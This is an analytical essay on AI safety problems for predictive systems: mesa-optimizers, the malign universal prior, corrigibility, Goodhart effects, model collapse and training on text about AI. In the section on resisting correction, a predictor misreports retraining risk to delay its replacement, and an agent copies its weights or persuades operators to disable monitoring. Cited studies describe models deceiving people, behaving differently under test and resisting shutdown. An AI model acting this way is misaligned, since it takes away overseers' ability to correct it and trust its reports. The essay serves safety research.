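A logical inductor also learns to trust its own axioms from experience, without running into the Löbian obstacle. It comes to expect that no particular search will find a contradiction in them, but never becomes certain that they are consistent in general.

These guarantees hold only in the long run. Somebody could set every probability to zero on day 23, and the system would still count as a logical inductor. The theorem therefore doesn't help us decide whether to trust the version from day 23.

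The proofs about logical induction involve imaginary traders who try to make money from the reasoner's errors, but the reasoner doesn't have to want anything. Trusting a later self's choices seems harder than trusting its beliefs, and the agent's version of the problem is further from a solution. Demski and colleagues want to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory, but report that logical induction doesn't yet support a suitable version of that theory.

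### Retraining as succession

A later version of the Scientist AI would come from a new training run on an enlarged dataset, which Bengio and colleagues allow. The new dataset contains the old one. If the prior also stays the same, the new posterior is the old one updated on the extra records, and the reflection principle holds between the two versions.

It may not hold between two real Predictors. Someone might delete records for legal reasons or change how the system writes them. Each trained Predictor also only approximates its posterior, and two training runs can produce different errors. If the old version outputs 0.10 and the new one outputs 0.40, the difference could come from better data or a worse training run.

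How people choose new records also matters. If they add records only for days when the bridge was closed, a naive learner will infer that it is nearly always closed. Bengio and colleagues treat the choice of each record as a separate variable, so in principle the posterior can account for the selection.

The Predictor's language includes statements about the answers that a system trained on any number of records will release, so people could ask the current version about its successor. They could also ask it about its own ideal posterior. Suppose *Q* gives a 70 per cent chance that the exact posterior for some event is 0.1 and a 30 per cent chance that it is 0.6. Its own answer for the event should be 0.25. If it says 0.10 instead, people can detect the inconsistency without knowing the right answer.

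None of this requires the current Predictor to approve of its successor. It doesn't choose the new records, set the training objective or decide when to switch, and it gains nothing if the new version is better. It has to forecast its successor's outputs only when they affect the answer to a question, such as whether a bank will survive a year in which the successor's risk estimates are public. Forecasting those outputs is a problem of modelling the world rather than of delegation, just as it would be if they came from a competitor's predictor.

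Trust would matter inside the system if the Scaffold used the old Predictor to check the new one. The old version would have to estimate how strongly a surprising answer was evidence about the world and how strongly it was evidence of a fault, as in the calculation that gave 0.57. The Scaffold supplies the preference for avoiding harm, but the old Predictor would still have to estimate how reliable the new one is.

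The people who retrain and rely on the system have a delegation problem in the original sense, because they have goals, they choose the successor, and it may know much more than they do. They can check its weather forecasts by waiting a week, and can compare versions on the fixed dataset. But neither method shows whether a surprising answer about the next thirty years comes from better knowledge or from a bad training run. Demski and colleagues think that when humans can trust AI systems is perhaps an even more important question than when AI systems can trust each other, and that their theorems are a long way from giving practical advice on either.

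### What a question refers to

A predictor faces a counterpart to the value loading problem because it has to work out what people mean by their questions, even though it doesn't adopt anyone's aims. MIRI asks how a system trying to learn what humans want would reliably identify "humans" in the world. A predictor has the same difficulty working out what "the bank" and "fail" refer to in a question.

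Bengio and colleagues require that the Predictor not confidently rule out the intended reading of a question unless the data justify it. Any remaining ambiguity should appear as uncertainty in the answer. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that "fail" means closing for good, which has a probability of 0.05, and a 20 per cent chance that it means needing a rescue, which has a probability of 0.5. The answer would be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. Because 0.14 is wrong on either reading, it is less useful to a depositor than to a cautious harm check, which benefits from still counting the more alarming reading.

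A harder problem is whether a system's answers match what it represents internally. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. Their main example involves a diamond in a vault with a camera. A model that predicts the camera's pictures might represent internally that a thief has replaced the diamond with a photograph. People train the model to answer whether the diamond is still there, using cases they can check. The model could learn to answer from its internal representation, or to give the answer that a person watching the camera would give. Both ways of answering fit the training cases, and they differ only when the pictures mislead the person.

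This can go wrong because the model may have learned to answer a different question from the one people meant to ask, even if it has no goal of deceiving anyone. An external predictor could make the same mistake, so the problem doesn't require the predictor to be embedded either.

LawZero partly addresses this by making the system put its reasoning into words. Contextualization lets a user ask whether the diamond is there instead of what a guard would say. If the Explainer's statements don't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues also expect a statement with the wrong meaning to fit the data less compactly, because it has to agree with paraphrases, translations, measurements and reports from many sources.

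That may not be enough to separate the two readings of the diamond question, "the diamond is there" and "a careful guard would say that the diamond is there." They agree in nearly every record, and they still agree after translation. Measurements help separate them only in cases where somebody has taken measurements. Bengio and colleagues propose testing pairs of questions that differ in this way, but have not reported any results.

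They acknowledge that the problem is not fully solved, because a network may contain beliefs that it can't express in words. Their formal standard of caution doesn't rule this out, because only confident answers that the posterior doesn't support violate it. A Predictor that had worked out where the diamond was but answered 0.5 would still pass.

### Goodhart's law for forecasts

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four forms. One appears as soon as someone uses scores to choose between predictors, but just scoring a finished predictor produces none of them.

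Regressional Goodhart comes from choosing by an imperfect measure, such as picking basketball players by height alone. Suppose a developer tests 100 predictors that each have a true average Brier penalty of 0.20, and luck typically shifts the measured penalty by about 0.01. The best measured penalty will be around 0.175, but that predictor's expected penalty on the next test is still 0.20. This happens even if nobody acts on the forecasts. A Bayesian estimate that allows for luck avoids overrating the selected predictor, but it requires a trustworthy prior.

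In extremal Goodhart, strong selection leads to unusual cases where the measure no longer works. Training alone can cause this if it finds a strange network that scores well on the dataset and badly elsewhere. The danger is greater when someone optimizes using the predictor's answers. An engineer might search ten million bridge designs for the one with the lowest predicted risk of collapse. Even if the predictor is accurate for almost all of them, the search will favor the odd designs whose risk the predictor badly underestimates.

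One remedy is quantilization, choosing at random from the best few per cent of a trusted set of options. If the average error over ordinary designs is at most 0.0001, a random choice from the best 1 per cent has an expected error of at most 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01, even if all the error is concentrated in that 1 per cent. This limits how the engineer uses the predictions without changing the predictor.

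Causal Goodhart requires someone to act on a correlation. A predictor may correctly forecast more accidents in towns with more ambulances, because bigger towns have more of both. The forecasts remain accurate until a council sells its ambulances to prevent accidents. The council should have asked how selling them would affect accidents, which is a different question from how many accidents towns with few ambulances have.

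Adversarial Goodhart requires something that works against the measure. A company might plant flattering reports about its bank to lower the bank's predicted risk of failure. This can happen even if the predictor has no goal, because the company has one. Contextualization helps as long as the system can learn which sources are unreliable. Demski and Garrabrant add that a large enough search will contain adversarial strategies, so the adversary doesn't have to be a person.

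### Resisting correction

Demski and colleagues frame corrigibility as a case of an AI system trusting humans, in which the system should not want to interfere when someone tries to modify it. A pure predictor meets this condition automatically because it has no preference about which version of itself runs later.

This depends on the predictor's answers having no hidden purpose. Suppose developers ask how likely a planned retraining is to make the forecasts worse, and the evidence supports 0.2. A pure predictor would answer 0.2, but one that preferred to stay in service might answer 0.7, which could delay its replacement as effectively as any physical resistance. LawZero relies on consequence invariance to prevent training from producing such a preference.

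How people use the predictions also matters. If developers replaced a version only when it predicted a low risk from retraining, the versions that happened to overstate that risk would stay in service longest. The developers' rule would favor these versions even though none of them wanted to survive.

Other parts of the system may have a stake even if the Predictor doesn't. If the Scaffold calls on an agent with goals, that agent may have a reason to resist correction. Bengio and colleagues include such resistance among the harms the Scaffold could check for, such as copying the system's weights to an outside server or persuading operators to turn off monitoring. The Predictor would have to estimate the chance of such actions, and its estimate would be useful only if training had not given any part of the Predictor a stake of its own.

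## Can parts of a predictor pursue goals that the whole lacks?

A predictor with no goals can still have parts that pursue them. A capable predictor comes from a training process that searches through a vast number of possible networks, or from a mixture that weights a vast number of hypotheses, and some of those networks or hypotheses may contain something with aims of its own. Demski and Garrabrant put this problem under subsystem alignment and suggest studying it in restricted kinds of optimisation, such as induction, so their list already covers systems that only predict.

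### Where an agent could be

Suppose people ask a predictor whether a bank will fail, and a speculator would profit if depositors wrongly thought the bank was safe. To forecast what the speculator will do, the predictor needs a model of what the speculator wants. The predictor merely describes this agent, so the speculator's aims affect the forecast only as facts about the speculator, just as a burglar's aims affect a detective's theory.

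A hostile hypothesis has more influence. It explains the predictor's data as chosen by somebody with an aim. The predictor uses its hypotheses to forecast everything, so if this one has most of the weight, that person controls the predictor's forecasts about the bank.

A mesa-optimizer is a process within a trained network's own computation that searches for outputs that meet an objective of its own, whether or not the network represents such a process. An ideal posterior would contain models of speculators and might contain hostile hypotheses, but it couldn't contain a mesa-optimizer, because Bayes' rule, not training, determines all its answers.

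### Why good behavior doesn't settle trust

Writing a program that searches for a good translation system is easier than writing a good translation system. If the problem is hard and the search is powerful, the system it finds may itself work by searching. Demski and Garrabrant call the original search the base optimizer, and they call a found system that also searches a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective only has to be useful in the cases the base optimizer checks, so a search for a system that makes pizza might find one whose objective is to knead dough. Demski and Garrabrant's real-world example is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things and sometimes manipulate evolution itself.

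The base optimizer checks a predictor for accuracy. A part with some other objective could pass every check by predicting accurately, then give a false answer later when doing so would serve its objective. Trainers might try to prevent this by staging the end of training many times, so that the system could never reliably distinguish the real end from a staged one. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this would be enough. Training usually achieves a low average error, but this kind of error comes when it does the most damage. Trainers also can't tell the system which moments matter most, because the method depends on the system being unable to identify them.

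They reduce the difficulty to a toy case. Suppose we want a program that only ever prints 1, and printing 0 would be a catastrophe. Suppose also that we can't understand code, so we can only run a program and watch its output. Some programs print 1 for a long time and then print 0. For each program *p*, let *W*ₚ be the time until its first 0, or infinity if it never prints 0. Among all programs of length *L*, the largest finite *W*ₚ is a form of the Busy Beaver function, BB(*L*). To be certain about a program of that length, we would have to watch it print 1 BB(*L*) times.

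BB(*L*) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Otherwise we could solve the halting problem. Given any program, we can write a second one that prints a 1 for each step the first takes and a 0 when the first stops. If we could calculate how many ones are enough to show that the first program will never stop, we could find out whether it ever stops by running the second program until it printed either a 0 or that many ones.

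Averaging over programs doesn't help much. Even if only one program of length *L* is this slow, BB(*L*) divided by the number of programs, which is exponential in *L*, still grows faster than any computable function. Limiting how much calculation a program can do doesn't avoid the problem either, because a slightly longer program can wait far longer.

No program in this example needs a goal, since a simple bug could cause the 0. The example is about what we can learn from behavior alone, and it gives us some reason to trust short programs, because adding an exception makes a program longer. Suppose a program that always prints 1 takes 10 bits. Adding an exception at an arbitrary moment in the first million steps takes about 20 more bits to specify the moment, so a mixture that favors short programs would give each such program about a millionth of the weight of the original. But this reason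 fails if a program contains something that can compute when to print the 0, instead of having the moment written in.

### The malign prior argument

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that parts of Solomonoff's mixture, also known as the universal prior, pursue goals that the whole lacks. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail. The mixture's predictions depend on which of the programs that fit the data so far have the most weight. The argument that some of these programs are hostile has six steps.

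1. A program's weight depends only on its length. A short program that runs for trillions of years has as much weight as an equally short one that finishes in a second.
2. Some short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, can produce very complicated patterns.
3. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve and spread.
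4. They work out that their physics is simple, so a short program could simulate their universe and print what happens at some easily described place in it. Whatever they write there counts as a prediction in somebody's universal prior.
5. They simulate other universes in which people use the universal prior to make important decisions, and write the data those people will see. Their program fits the data and keeps its weight.
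6. When an important question comes up, they write whatever answer serves their aims.

Xu estimates that such a program could be very short, between 10 and 1,000 bytes allowing for error. The rules of the Game of Life take about 4 bytes in a suitable language, a starting pattern might take 8, and a rule for which cell to read might take 2.

The hostile program has to compete with an honest program that simulates our universe and prints what the predictor's camera records, so being short isn't enough. The honest program has to specify where in the universe the camera is. The beings in the other universe also have to choose which data to imitate, but they only care about data that affect important decisions. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favors these beings, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the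 rest would save 20 to 30 bits for the universes and another 10 for the decisions.

The outcome is very sensitive to program length, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the honest program needs 900 bits, 500 for our universe and 400 to find the camera. The hostile one needs 850, with 600 for its universe, 50 for the reading rule and 200 for the beings' choice of what to imitate. The hostile program then has 2⁵⁰ times the weight, about a million billion, and the mixture predicts whatever the beings want. If finding the camera took 300 bits instead of 400, the honest program would have 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the hostile one. Nobody knows the real numbers anywhere near this accurately.

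### Objections to the argument

Xu argues that a hostile program can predict well and then lie without anyone writing the lie into it. The program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the beings who evolve there decide when to lie. Xu is replying to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that just predicts well. This is true when a programmer writes in the exception, like the 0 in the toy case.

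A more serious difficulty is that those beings can't see which cells the program prints, or whether it swaps 0 and 1 when it prints a given cell. Critics of Christiano's argument have pointed out that the beings could infer only that their world has so far resembled somebody's data, which is a reason to leave their world alone. Christiano answers that they could rank the possible reading rules by simplicity and write to the places that the simplest ones would read. This would work only if the simplest rules have most of the weight among those that fit the data.

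The beings also need enough computing power. nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* that using the prior must take more power than understanding it well enough to control it, or the beings couldn't predict the predictor. Someone replied to the post that such gaps are common, because different algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. That is plausible for everyday problems, but it isn't evidence that anyone could forecast important decisions made in another universe.

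If many civilisations tried to influence the same answer, their efforts might cancel out. Xu doubts this because weight falls exponentially with length, so the simplest civilisation might have most of the influence.

Bounded loss, the guarantee that a mixture never falls far behind any of its hypotheses, does not rule out the attack either. In the comments under a later post, one reader argued that it does for a version of the mixture that a computer could run. Another replied that a hypothesis with goals can wait as long as it likes before making a false prediction. Suppose two hypotheses have agreed for years, and the hostile one has 1,000 times the weight of the honest one. The honest hypothesis then gives a probability of 0.9 that the bank will fail this week, and the hostile one gives 0.001. The mixture gives about 0.002. If the bank fails, the mixture falls about 9 bits behind the honest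 hypothesis, which is within the limit of 10. The hostile hypothesis loses most of its advantage but still has just over half the weight.

### A flaw that comes from leaving the predictor out

Even if the beings could do all this, it isn't clear that the mixture's predictions would be wrong. If simple universes contain many simulations of people like us, perhaps we should also expect somebody to interfere. Wyeth used to think so, according to *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025).

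Wyeth changed position because Solomonoff's method doesn't include the assumption that it is running on a computer. Its hypotheses allow its data to come from the inside of a star as easily as from a camera attached to a machine that makes predictions. The method therefore assigns a low probability to its data coming from a predictor's camera. A hypothesis about beings who only simulate decision-makers makes that source likely, and so gains weight. People don't need such an explanation, since they already know that anything reasoning about the universe is part of it. Wyeth compares the mixture's reasoning to an argument that because you are a thinking being and not a rock, a thinking being must have created the universe.

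Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice. The hostile universe has to be simple, evolve life fairly early, have a lot of spare computing power and contain beings who care strongly about other universes. That universe's advantage also shrinks with time. A short description can pick out only a limited number of moments, so if the important ones pass without interference, the mixture gradually assigns less probability to interference.

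The universal prior is impossible to compute, but computable functions can approximate it more and more closely, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) explains. The paper's title describes language models as such approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives a reason not to rely on this comparison. The prior depends on the choice of universal computer, and different choices give different predictions until there are enough data. A hostile program that is short on one machine may be long on another, and nobody can say which machine a neural network resembles.

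Some versions of the argument don't need the universal prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff's method and that a more general one can replace it. A review under Xu's post similarly argues that the danger arises for any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations, can reason about which universes contain simulators, and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. Such a reasoner can think about another universe in general terms, as people do when they discuss the argument, without having to simulate it.

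*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes how this could affect ordinary questions. A predictor that suspects its data come from a simulation might forecast that the operators will suddenly alter the world. The suspicion matters most when people ask about unlikely situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor gives a one-in-a-million chance that it is in a simulation whose operators interfere. Someone asks what would follow from an event that has a probability of one in 100 million in the ordinary world and one in ten in such a simulation. Given the event, the probability of the simulation is

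$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{10^{-6} \times 0.1 + 10^{-8}} \approx 0.91$$

so the answer would be mostly about what the operators might do next.

The Scientist AI's approach to data may help, because its hypotheses are about banks and newspapers rather than a stream of camera readings, and each record identifies its source. But the Predictor also has to explain why these records are in its dataset, and a simulator could be part of the explanation.

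Bengio and colleagues have two replies to the worry that a malicious agent might dominate the posterior. People could detect the agent by asking for explanations of the data, and the posterior would give a high probability to the harm the agent was likely to do, so the Scaffold would release less. This works for a speculator hiding in the world, but less well for simulators who arrange the data so that releasing an answer looks harmless, because the posterior would then give harm a low probability. Bengio and colleagues also expect mechanisms capable of a difficult harmful plan to occupy only a small part of a broad prior. But Christiano's argument implies that such mechanisms can arise from very short programs.

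### The bound on dangerous Predictors

A mesa-optimizer in *Q*'s weights would be a different failure, because it would make *Q* depart from the posterior. Consequence invariance removes any reward for influencing the world, but training could still produce a mesa-optimizer by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability of this with a theorem.

They start with a harmful event *H* that the designers choose. They compare the odds of *H* when the Scaffold releases *Q*'s answers with the odds if it never answered anything, using the ideal posterior *P*ₙ for both. *Q* is dangerous if the logarithm of the odds rises by more than a limit, *A*_safe. A limit of 0.1, for example, would let the odds rise by about 11 per cent. The theorem is that at every step of training

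$$\Pr(Q \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues define the two terms by sorting all possible Predictors into loss bands, so that the Predictors in a band have nearly the same training loss. Within each band, some fraction of randomly initialised Predictors is dangerous, and *R*_shell is the largest such fraction. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

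An example with invented numbers shows how the proof works. Say *C*_bad is 1,000 and there are only two bands. The dangerous fraction at initialisation is one in a billion in the first band and one in a trillion in the second, so *R*_shell is one in a billion. After training, the fractions are at most 1,000 times larger, or one in a million and one in a billion. If 40 per cent of training runs end in the first band and 60 per cent in the second, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.6 × 10⁻⁹, or about 4 in 10 million. This is below the bound of 1,000 × 10⁻⁹, or one in a million. If *C*_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1 and would rule out nothing.

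The case for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine *Q* checking a mental-health chatbot's replies, where the harmful event is severe harm to many initially healthy users. *Q* might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

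They also give a geometric version, which treats *Q*'s errors as an arrow equally likely to point in any direction in a space with *d* dimensions, only *m* of which matter for the harm. On average, those *m* dimensions account for *m*/*d* of the arrow's squared length. If *m* is 10,000 and *d* is a billion, that is one part in 100,000. If danger required a share of at least 1 per cent, their formula puts the chance of reaching it below one in 10 to the power of 12 million.

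These tiny numbers depend on the errors being independent. If one Predictor in a billion contains a single rule that makes it approve this kind of conversation, the dangerous fraction is at least one in a billion, whatever the calculation for independent errors gives. A mesa-optimizer would likewise produce many errors from a single cause. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the independent case is only an illustration, and that the geometric argument could fail if the training loss hardly penalises the harmful directions.

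The low-loss bands, which matter most, present another difficulty. Randomly initialised networks almost never predict well, so *R*_shell in these bands concerns only the very few that do, and nobody could generate enough random networks to examine them. We can't infer how many of these good predictors work by planning from the fact that most random networks are too disorganised to pursue anything.

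The case for a small *C*_bad rests on consequence invariance, which means that training could favor dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as the slope of the loss. But that correlation may be more than a coincidence. If training finds networks that plan more easily than it finds other networks with the same loss, *C*_bad could be enormous. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a harmless stand-in for danger to test whether the features that guide training can predict which networks in a band are dangerous.

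The theorem therefore mostly divides the problem in two. Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality assuming a limit on *C*_bad, but they don't prove that either term is small, and they say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They also assume that the Scaffold would be safe if it used the exact posterior. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this, because many acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or a rigged prior or dataset.

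For readers who doubt the assumption about *C*_bad, they offer a simpler result. With enough computation, *Q* approaches *P*ₙ, so the system becomes as safe as it would be with the exact posterior. But this holds only in the limit, and developers will have to use a network that has not reached it.

### What experiments could show

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments on either term. They propose training many networks from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones in the bands where training ends up. Finding many would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it. Testing the program that prints 1 has the same weakness, because a single 0 would settle the question but no practical number of 1s would.

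Language models provide some evidence that training can lead to goal-directed behavior. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which models deceived people, behaved differently when they detected a test, or resisted being shut down. But those studies mainly used models that developers had first trained to predict text and then trained further, often by rewarding answers people liked, so they can't show whether prediction alone would have produced the same behavior. Even a model trained only to predict text might act like a schemer because it is continuing a story about one, in which case the schemer is an agent the model describes.

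To separate these possibilities, researchers could train networks only to predict, on data that left out some crucial cases, and then check whether the networks' errors in those cases consistently favored one outcome. Errors that kept favoring the same outcome when the researchers changed the wording, the characters and the apparent author would suggest a mesa-optimizer, while errors that varied with these changes would suggest an imitated character.

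### Embeddedness or search?

A predictor outside the world could also have hostile hypotheses. Solomonoff's mixture contains every program, including those that simulate scheming civilisations, and it would contain them even if nobody ran it. The toy case doesn't depend on embedding either, since a program that prints a 0 after a trillion ones is just as hard to recognise from outside the world.

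Mesa-optimizers come from search. The ideal mixture has unlimited computing power and can weigh every program, so it doesn't need to search. A predictor smaller than its world can't weigh every program, so in practice its designers have to search for a network that works. Being inside the world is one reason a predictor's resources are limited, but a small predictor outside the world couldn't weigh every program either.

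Two parts of the malign prior argument do involve being inside a world. One is the flaw Wyeth identifies, that the mixture has no place for itself in the universe it describes. The other is the motive, since the simulated beings gain from controlling the predictor's answers only if somebody reads those answers and acts on them in a world the beings care about. Xu notes that if every civilisation thought the universal prior too dangerous to use for decisions, none would have a reason to manipulate it.

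## What would a problem list written for predictors contain?

At least two published lists of problems start from prediction instead of agency. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (January 2023) considers how people could use a powerful predictor by asking it what somebody would write. Bengio and colleagues give numbered requirements for the Scientist AI Predictor and state what their argument leaves out. Neither sets out to list the problems of being inside the world, but both cover several of them.

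### Two lists that start from prediction

*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a language model as a forecaster of what its "cameras" will show. The camera here is the whole procedure that turns events in the world into training text. A user supplies the beginning of a document, and the model predicts the rest.

The paper describes several possible problems as minor. The model may treat a textbook with an ambitious title as an April Fools' joke. It may detect that a user made up the beginning of the document, and predict a longer request instead of an answer. If it infers that it is predicting its own output, any output would be correct. It may treat a video that breaks the laws of physics as a scene from a film. The people it simulates may also notice that they are in a simulation.

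The problems the paper calls major include self-fulfilling prophecies and the predictor giving weight to the possibility that its data come from a simulation. Another is that the predictor may imitate an AI system. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. In the same way, the better the work a user asks for, the higher the probability the predictor assigns to an AI having written it. It would then predict what that AI would write, even if the AI had bad aims. GPT-3.5, then a current model, ended an article on the future of AI by crediting it to "an AI writer".

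Most of these difficulties arise because the user asks what document would appear. The Scientist AI Predictor answers whether a statement is true, so Bengio and colleagues say little about jokes or imaginary authors. Their requirements include realizability, contextualized data, treating answers as interventions and the ban on feedback from consequences. They also require every future event to share a causal mechanism with some past event, so that what the Predictor learns from old bank failures applies to new ones. An external predictor would need that assumption too. The dataset must also reveal more of the world's causal structure as it grows.

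Their argument doesn't cover adversarial questions, prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a system reads), or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. It also covers only one Predictor at a time.

The two lists partly complement each other. The 2023 paper discusses predictors that forecast one another, but mostly assumes that the predictor already has a good model of the world. The 2026 paper examines what such a model requires and leaves the interaction of predictors to future work. Both papers mention that a predictor's answers can affect later training data, but neither lists this as a separate problem.

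### Past answers and later evidence

Bengio and colleagues consider only causal models in which a Predictor's answers can't have caused the records that trained it. This is reasonable for a single version, because the records come before its answers. But earlier versions' answers may have caused some of those records, or prevented people from collecting others.

Suppose a water company uses a predictor every morning to estimate how likely an inspection is to find a leak in each of two districts, then sends its only inspector to the district with the higher estimate. In the old town, 100 of 1,000 past inspections found a leak, so the estimate is 10 per cent. At the harbor, only 2 of 25 did, so the estimate is 8 per cent. The true rate at the harbor is 20 per cent, but even at that rate, 25 inspections will find two or fewer leaks about one time in ten. The inspector therefore goes to the old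 town every day. After a year, the company retrains the predictor on 365 new inspections, all from the old town, and both estimates stay roughly the same.

No accuracy score would reveal the mistake, because the old town forecasts are accurate and nobody tests the harbor forecasts. The records list every place the inspector went, so the predictor can account for how the company chose them. But it has no new evidence about the harbor, because its own answers kept the inspector away. This isn't performative prediction, because those answers had no effect on the pipes.

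### Training on model output

The feedback is more direct when a model's own output becomes training data. Suppose a program estimates the variance of people's heights from ten measurements, generates ten new heights with that variance, and repeats the process with the generated heights. The simplest estimate of variance from ten measurements is 10 per cent too low on average. After 20 rounds, the expected variance is therefore 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of its starting value, and the data contain almost no very tall or very short people.

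Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that errors build up first and rare events later disappear for good, as *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) recounts. The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse.

A result from November 2026 is more reassuring. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a model that estimates the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. In each round it receives a new batch that mixes real data with its own output, and it can't tell them apart. It keeps all the earlier data too. They prove that its estimates converge to the truth exactly when

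$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Here α*ₜ* is the expected share of batch *t* that the model generated, *n*ₜ is the size of the batch, and *N*ₜ₊₁ is the size of the whole dataset after the batch is added. Each term is the share of the dataset that is real data added in that round. If the batches are of equal size, *n*ₜ/*N*ₜ₊₁ is roughly 1/*t*. If a tenth of every batch is real, the sum behaves like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the model avoids collapse. If the real share shrinks like 1/*t*, the terms shrink like 1/*t*², so the sum stays finite and the estimates don't converge to the truth.

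Convergence can be very slow, though. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error in the mean falls at the same rate as with real data alone, so doubling the dataset roughly halves the mean squared error. If more than half is generated, the error falls more slowly. At nine tenths, the same recursion implies that halving the mean squared error takes about 32 times as much data.

The review and the theorem differ partly because they cover different arrangements of training data. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models can avoid collapse if generated data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. Turgeman and Tirer assume accumulation and a steady supply of new real data. Neither condition helps with the harbor, where the company already adds real data every day and throws nothing away.

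Counting the items in a category can also hide a loss within it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) describes an image generator that was repeatedly retrained on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and its own output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. Noise added to the images between rounds can cause this, because it blurs the real bags and makes some other items look somewhat like bags.

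The models in these experiments generate data, whereas the Scientist AI Predictor would assign probabilities to statements. Its published forecasts would enter later datasets as records of what it had predicted, but people would decide which ones to repeat. *Technohybridism* observes that people or institutions have to select text before it persists and becomes training data. If newspapers quoted only alarming forecasts, a later version could be trained on a distorted record of what earlier versions had predicted.

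### Training on text about AI

Training data also contain descriptions of AI systems and the people who use them. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that descriptions of AI users affect how much language models trust and cooperate with others. The evidence is more detailed for descriptions of the systems themselves.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one model's documents AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it questions with two options, one of them misaligned.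 In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

The invented documents covered situations from the first set of questions, which came from articles. The second set came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The figures are the percentage of misaligned choices before any further training:

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
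|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about bad behavior added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about good behavior added | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions, but the bad examples had only a small effect that did not carry over. A model that picked at random would score 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 may partly reflect less consistent answers.

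The difference between the first and last models also persisted after further training as a chat assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text after this further training. The experiment therefore supports the claim that text about AI affects AI behavior, but only weakly supports the fear that stories about bad AI produce bad AI.

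Explanations of behavior can matter as well as examples of it. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that language models could become broadly misaligned under realistic training conditions. Documents that broke the conceptual link between exploiting flaws in a reward and behaving badly in general removed the effect.

A model that predicts what "an AI" would do uses text about AI systems as evidence about its own next words. People can then write about what the model does, and later models will train on that writing. Tice and colleagues tested only the first half of this loop, the text's effect on the model. A predictor that reported its posterior would be less exposed, because stories about lying AI systems are not evidence about whether a bridge is closed. They would still be evidence, possibly misleading, about what its successor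 will say.

### Selection by results

In all these cases the predictor's data change without any part of the system trying to change them. In 2020, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike examined whether a system could have an incentive to cause such changes, which they called auto-induced distributional shift. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) cites their work to explain how a predictor could learn to influence outcomes even if its training never calculates the effects of its answers. Population-based training, for example, runs several models side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best.

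Suppose each model in the population forecasts ticket sales for its own copy of the earlier festival, where announcements of 0.9 and 0 both prove correct. Ordinary training would not move a model away from either announcement. But models that announce 0 score better, so the copying step would gradually fill the population with them, and the festivals would lose their audiences.

### Asking a predictor for success

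Users can turn a predictor into something that acts, without changing how it works, by asking it what a successful person would do next and then doing that. A model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can play chess this way. But *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons it may play badly even if it predicts grandmasters perfectly.

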